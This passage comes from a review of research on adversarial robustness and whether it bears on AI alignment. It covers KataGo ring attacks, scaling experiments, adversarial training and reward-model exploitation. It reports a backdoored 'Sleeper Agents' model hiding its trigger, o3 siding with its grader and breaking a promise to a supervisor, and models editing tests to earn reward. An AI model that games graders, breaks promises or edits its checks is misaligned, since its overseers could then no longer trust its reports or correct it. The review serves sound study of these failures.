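Daniel Filan, also a safety researcher, questioned whether imitation learning is as safe as the post suggests. He argued that a system rewarded for matching people could first do something quite unlike them, such as installing surveillance or making them easier to predict, and then match them better. Gleave replied that training on a fixed set of past demonstrations would not reward this, but that continually comparing the system with live human choices could.

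### Image classifiers as a small version of alignment

Stanislav Fort, who works on defences for image classifiers, bases his case on what adversarial examples show about learning. People can tell a tortoise from a tank but can't write down how they do it, so developers teach the skill to a network indirectly, through labelled pictures. The resulting network agrees with people on almost all images, including new and noisy ones. Yet nearly every picture has adversarial versions that an attacker can easily find, even though random testing almost never reveals them.

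Fort thinks teaching an AI system human values has the same structure. The values are in people's heads, developers convey them through examples, and ordinary tests show good agreement on average but miss rare, disastrous exceptions. He compares adversarial training, which corrects errors one at a time, with chatbot guardrails, which users regularly get around. He thinks researchers should solve the problem for images first, because it is more limited, has established benchmarks and must be solved on the way to alignment anyway.

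The forum post *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024) similarly presents adversarial examples as evidence that deep learning's apparent success hides something. Nicholas Carlini, a leading researcher on adversarial attacks and a co-author of "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety", takes a related view in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. He regards an altered picture of a cat as a sign of something more fundamental, not as a real threat.

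Carlini is much less encouraging about how soon anyone will solve the problem. In the same talk he described a defence, published at a top computer security conference, that he broke by changing one character in the code. The change reversed the direction of the attack's steps, and the model's accuracy fell from 92% on clean images to 5% under attack. He found this worrying because image classifiers are the part of the field that researchers know best how to test. Fort himself quotes him telling an AI safety workshop in 2024 that his field had written over 9,000 papers in ten years and made no progress, and that alignment researchers had a harder problem and less time.

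It is harder to say what the errors reveal about concepts. *Adversarial Spheres* (2017), an earlier paper by Gilmer and colleagues, proves a result about an artificial task in which the inputs are points on spheres in d dimensions. If a model misclassifies even a small, fixed share of the points, a typical point is within a distance on the order of 1/√d of an error. This distance shrinks from about 0.1 in 100 dimensions to 0.01 in 10,000, and an image has a dimension for every pixel value. On that task, then, a model can have adversarial examples just because it is slightly inaccurate, even if its concepts are not peculiarly inhuman. The proof does not cover photographs, and on other data the distance also depends on how the errors are spread out. Almost every input is close to an error if the errors form many tiny patches, but this may not be true if they form a few large patches with the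 same total area.

Gleave thought people might also have adversarial examples, since nobody can calculate gradients through a human brain to look for them. Fort expects that no small change could make a person mistake a cat for a rocket, even with complete access to the brain, although he acknowledges some evidence that adversarial images affect people who see them for only 40 to 60 milliseconds. If Fort is right, human and machine vision differ in this respect. Showing that a system trained on human values has the same kind of errors would still take further argument, especially since people agree far more on what a tortoise is than on what is good.

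### How much depends on the definition

On a narrow definition, a system is aligned if it has the goals its designers intended. A self-driving car that misreads an altered stop sign still has the goal of stopping at stop signs, so the attack is a failure of security or competence. Fort's analogy suggests a wider definition, in which a system is aligned when it reaches the conclusions a person would. Every adversarial example is then a small case of misalignment. People using these two definitions could agree on the results of Kurakin's experiments and still disagree about whether he was studying alignment.

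"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" treats robustness and alignment as two of four separate problems, the others being monitoring and external safety. For Hendrycks and colleagues, robustness means withstanding adversaries and unusual events, while alignment means building models that represent human values and safely optimise them. But they include the gaming of proxies under alignment, as when a program playing a boat-racing game scored highly by going the wrong way, catching fire and hitting other boats. They hold that a learned stand-in for human values must also be robust to systems with an incentive to game it. Their version of alignment therefore still requires robustness at the point where Gleave's argument applies.

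Calling robustness a safety problem is less contentious than calling it an alignment problem. *AI Safety for Everyone*, a 2025 review by Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, counts robustness work as safety research. But safety is a broader category than alignment, and official usage varies. In its 2023 risk framework, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology treats safety and security as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI. Gleave warned against equating safety with adversarial robustness.

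Choosing a definition of alignment settles whether Kurakin's photographs count as an alignment problem, but it does not settle the dispute about training. If a system learns from a fooled reward model to pursue something its designers did not want, it is misaligned even in the narrow sense. Whether that happens depends on how quickly training finds the reward model's errors, how quickly people can correct them, and whether the behaviour rewarded in the meantime is harmful or merely useless. It also depends on whether the errors become rarer as models improve, and whether they do so fast enough to offset the growing ability of systems to exploit them.

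## What later experiments show about the dispute

In 2023, Gleave and Greenblatt argued largely from what they expected to happen, but experiments can settle parts of their disagreement. Researchers have since measured whether larger and more capable models are harder to fool, whether training on attacks removes the weakness or only protects against the attacks used, and whether systems in training learn to tailor their behavior to whatever scores them.

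### Superhuman play with a blind spot

Go is a good test of whether robustness comes with ability, because the best programs play far better than any human, they learn by playing opponents who are trying to win, and an attacker can only place stones or pass. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest public Go program. The attacking program could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its parameters or compute gradients through it, so it had less access than Kurakin's attacks did.

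The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without any look-ahead search, by getting it to pass too early. The researchers blocked this with a hand-written rule and trained a new attacker, which got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. This attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo using 4,096 search steps per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. It won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million steps, which take over an hour per move on good home hardware. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until a move before the capture.

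The attacking program loses to amateur Go players. But one of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its strategy from its games and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones.

Wang and colleagues acknowledged that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable. One possible cause was KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its picture of the board from small patches. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this by training a professional-level program that used a vision transformer instead. A retrained attacker beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 search steps, again by capturing a ring. They still suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never face an opponent that exploits its weaknesses.

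### What extra size buys

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues varied model size in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024). They turned language models from two families, ranging from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, into classifiers for tasks such as spotting spam. Their attacks added a short string to a text without changing its correct label.

Before adversarial training, larger models were harder to fool on some tasks but not on others. When the models judged film reviews, the main attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model in one family and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, one model was easier to fool than another a fiftieth of its size. On a task that involved comparing word lengths, size made no difference.

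In Howe's experiments, adversarial training helped models of every size. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation. This partly matches Kurakin's findings that larger networks gained more from adversarial training and that size alone did not reliably help. But Howe's larger models kept whatever lead they started with and did not extend it.

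Howe and colleagues also compared the costs of attack and defence. Let D be the computation spent on adversarial training, and A the computation an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time. On a logarithmic plot their results fall roughly on straight lines, which means that

A = c · Dˢ

The exponent s was below 1 for every model size, so when a defender doubles D, the attacker needs less than twice as much compute. With a hypothetical s of 0.5, the attacker would need about 1.4 times as much. However, c grew with model size. If that continued, attacking a large enough model would take more compute than defending it. This extrapolates from classifiers with a single kind of defence, whereas companies use several at once.

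Making an attack require more computation does not necessarily stop it. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compared chat models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The largest took 20 times as much computation to break with a computation-heavy attack, but only 2.8 times as much with one that needed little computation. The attacks' success rates were similar at all sizes.

Image models show much the same pattern. In *Dithering Defense* (2026), undefended models of three sizes all scored below 1.6% on an image-retrieval test when attacked. The defence, which redraws each picture with fewer colour levels, worked better on the larger models.

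*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) seems to point the other way, but it tested attacks that weren't optimised against a particular model, such as random noise, masks and changes of artistic style. Across 36 vision models, a tenfold increase in model size cut the success of these attacks by 13.4% on average. Larger models do seem to handle such changes better, but Kurakin's attacks, and the errors Gleave worries about, come from a search for the model's mistakes.

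A comparison from June 2026 separates the effects of size and training more cleanly. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) connected different image encoders, the networks that turn a picture into numbers, to the same 7-billion-parameter language model. They then attacked the images at ε = 8, with full access to the system. The captioning score measures how closely the model's captions match human ones.

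| Image encoder | Captioning, clean | Captioning, attacked | Questions answered, clean | Questions answered, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 0% |
| Adversarially trained, same size | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |

Since the two encoders are the same size, the difference must come from their training. The second was trained with adversarial examples on a web-scale collection of images and captions. A larger encoder with the same training scored only about four points higher under attack on one of the captioning sets. The training helped a great deal, but even the better system lost more than half its captioning score under attack.

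### Curing the fault or patching the cases

Kurakin's network learned to resist one-step attacks but not iterative ones, and it did slightly worse than an ordinary network against the basic iterative method. He and his co-authors suggested that resisting such a large class of inputs might require much larger models.

Mądry and colleagues succeeded on small images in 2017 by training against a strong iterative attack with a random starting point. Their aim can be written as

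minimise over θ: average of [ maximum over |δ| ≤ ε of J(X + δ, y) ]

where θ stands for the network's parameters and δ for the perturbation. The attacker's search for the worst δ happens inside the training loop. The maximum covers only changes within ε.

Within that limit, the method now works on ImageNet too. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, studied four classifiers trained on three-step attacks at ε = 4. On a sample of 1,000 images, the best one correctly classified 79.7% of clean images and 62.3% under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. Kurakin's network scored 7.5% at the same ε against his strongest iterative attack. The tests differ, but the gap is much too large for that to explain.

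Reznik and colleagues tested whether such classifiers had also learned to sort pictures as people do, which is close to Fort's concern about human concepts. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures to which two robust classifiers confidently gave different labels, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each classifier matched a person's choice about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%), while the majority choice of the other participants matched it about 86% of the time.

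The figure of one half is weak evidence against the four classifiers. Exactly one of the two disagreeing classifiers matches any given answer, so the four had to average about 50%. The figure does show that none of them matched human answers noticeably better than the others. A better test is how 17 other robust classifiers did on the same pictures, which had not been chosen to make those 17 disagree. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Adversarial training had made these networks more robust, but they still did not categorize pictures the way people do.

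Experiments on text and games add evidence about failures that were not in the training set. In 2022 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to build a text classifier that would almost never miss a description of someone being injured. Adversarial training made failures slower to find, but people still found them. In 2024 "Sleeper Agents" reported a worse outcome. Its researchers had given language models a hidden bad behaviour that a trigger in the prompt would set off. Adversarial training could teach such a model to recognise its real trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour from testers instead of removing it. The result shows that training can fail to remove such a fault, but because the researchers planted it, the experiment doesn't measure how often such faults arise.

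The Go programs had a fault that nobody planted. After the ring attack became public, KataGo's developer started a small share of its training games from positions where the attack was under way. The original attacker almost stopped winning. Wang and colleagues trained it further, and it was soon winning 47% of games against the patched program at 4,096 search steps. The developer added more positions, and Tseng and colleagues trained another attacker, which won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 steps. They also found an unrelated attack that makes KataGo needlessly give away two stones. This attack won 91% of games against a slightly older version at 512 steps, but worked less well when KataGo searched more.

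Tseng and colleagues then ran nine rounds of the arms race between attack and defence. Each defender learned to beat the earlier attackers. The last defender still lost 81% of games at 512 search steps to a new attacker that had used less than 5% as much computation. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring, which a human beginner can learn to avoid after a short explanation. The program had apparently learned to handle particular rings without learning the general pattern.

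The training did make the program harder to beat, though. The same attacker won only 4% of games when the defender used 4,096 steps. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, and that the bottleneck is producing the attacks, because finding them took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them.

Howe and colleagues found a similar limit in language models. They trained models on attacks that added a string at the end of a text, then tested them with the string in other positions. Large models kept most of their resistance when the string came nine tenths of the way through the text, while small models kept less. No model reliably resisted the string at the start. Larger models therefore generalized further from their training, but not to every case that a person would regard as the same trick.

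Adversarial training can also make a system worse if its underlying network is fragile. When Malik and colleagues adversarially trained the system with the standard image encoder, its captioning score on clean images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and its score under strong attack dropped to zero. With the robust encoder, the same training raised the system's question-answering accuracy under attack from 25.9% to 30.2%.

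Deployed defences have improved through other methods. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers of 2025 are separate models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs for a few kinds of dangerous content. Testers spent thousands of hours on an early version without finding a general method that defeated it on most of the test questions, although someone found such a method for a later version in a public challenge. The classifiers have a narrower job than the image defences because they only have to block certain harmful answers, not get every input right. They are therefore good evidence that defenders can make attacks much harder, but weaker evidence that anyone has removed the underlying fault.

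### Learning to please the grader

In 2022, Leo Gao and two colleagues at OpenAI made the classic measurement of how a system exploits its reward model. They used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and optimised a language model against the imitations. The imitations' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. Larger imitations and more training data reduced this decline, which fits Greenblatt's view that the problem is partly one of efficiency.

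Size protects a reward model less reliably when someone attacks it deliberately. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested three strong reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the hardest to fool, and one attack, which inserts a sentence into the text, worked better on larger models.

A system could also learn something more general than a particular mistake, namely to work out what its grader wants and supply it. This is hard to detect, because a system that follows its grader and one that follows its developers behave alike whenever the two want the same thing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, got round this by changing what the model believed. They took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement-learning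 run without safety training, and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded some feature of the code and the developer preferred its opposite. In the other copy's documents the preferences were reversed. The measure is

gap = R(grader wants it, developer does not) − R(developer wants it, grader does not)

where R is the share of answers that have the feature. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The features were trivial ones, such as single or double quotation marks, so that neither choice was better in itself. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model sided with the grader more and more as training went on. Conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as users against developers, changed comparatively little.

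The team then tested honesty instead of quotation marks. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but can finish its task only by using it. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

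These results come from one training run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks. On three of four tests, the method also wrongly put the grader slightly ahead in a model that the team had trained to favour users. Højmark and colleagues blame weak training of that model rather than the method. The change between early and late versions is more trustworthy than the size of any single gap, because both versions read the same documents.

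This evidence favours Gleave over Greenblatt on the harm a fooled grader can do. Greenblatt expected a less useful system rather than a dangerous one, but a broken promise is more than a loss of usefulness. The evidence also complicates Greenblatt's remedy of correcting errors as they appear, because a model that correctly guesses its grader's wishes gets high marks and gives reviewers nothing to correct. However, the experiment used invented documents to supply the bad incentive, and it did not test whether regular retraining would have removed the tendency.

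Other models have exploited real flaws in their graders. Redwood Research trained two models on coding tasks in which automatic tests decided the reward, and both learned to edit the tests. Højmark and colleagues found that the average gap in favour of the grader had risen from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

Neither Gao's experiment nor Højmark's involves tiny perturbations. Gao's language model could write any text, and Højmark and colleagues changed a model's beliefs instead of disguising an input. Both results bear on whether training pushes systems towards their graders' preferences, but they cannot show whether a network that resists Kurakin's images would make a better grader.

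### Carlini's warning, two years on

In his 2024 talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini advised his audience to choose problems that do not contain the adversarial-example problem, because otherwise "you're going to lose." He drew this lesson from his field's nearly 10,000 papers. In 2020 the best defences for small images had been improving so steadily that he could imagine about 90% accuracy under attack by the time of the talk, but progress levelled off.

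He has been mostly right about images. The 62.3% that Reznik and colleagues report for ImageNet is a real advance on 2016, but an attacker who changes each pixel value by at most 4 can still defeat the classifier on more than a third of pictures. Commercial systems also remain vulnerable. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows GPT-5, Gemini and Claude all describing an altered picture of a panda as a dog, though such examples do not show how often an attack works.

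Carlini also expected defences for language models to be harder to judge than defences for images. Gleave asked him whether text might be easier to defend, since it offers an attacker far fewer possible inputs. Carlini thought it might, but said he could check an image defence in two days and nobody knew how to do the same for a language model. Howe and colleagues worked mainly with classifiers, where a wrong label is unambiguous. They faced the difficulty Carlini described when they tested whether chat models refused harmful requests, and had to use another language model as the judge.

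The more successful defences since then, such as Anthropic's classifiers, have tended to follow his advice, though their designers may not have had it in mind. Developers who train a system against a learned grader have less room to choose an easier problem, because the search for the grader's mistakes is built into the training.
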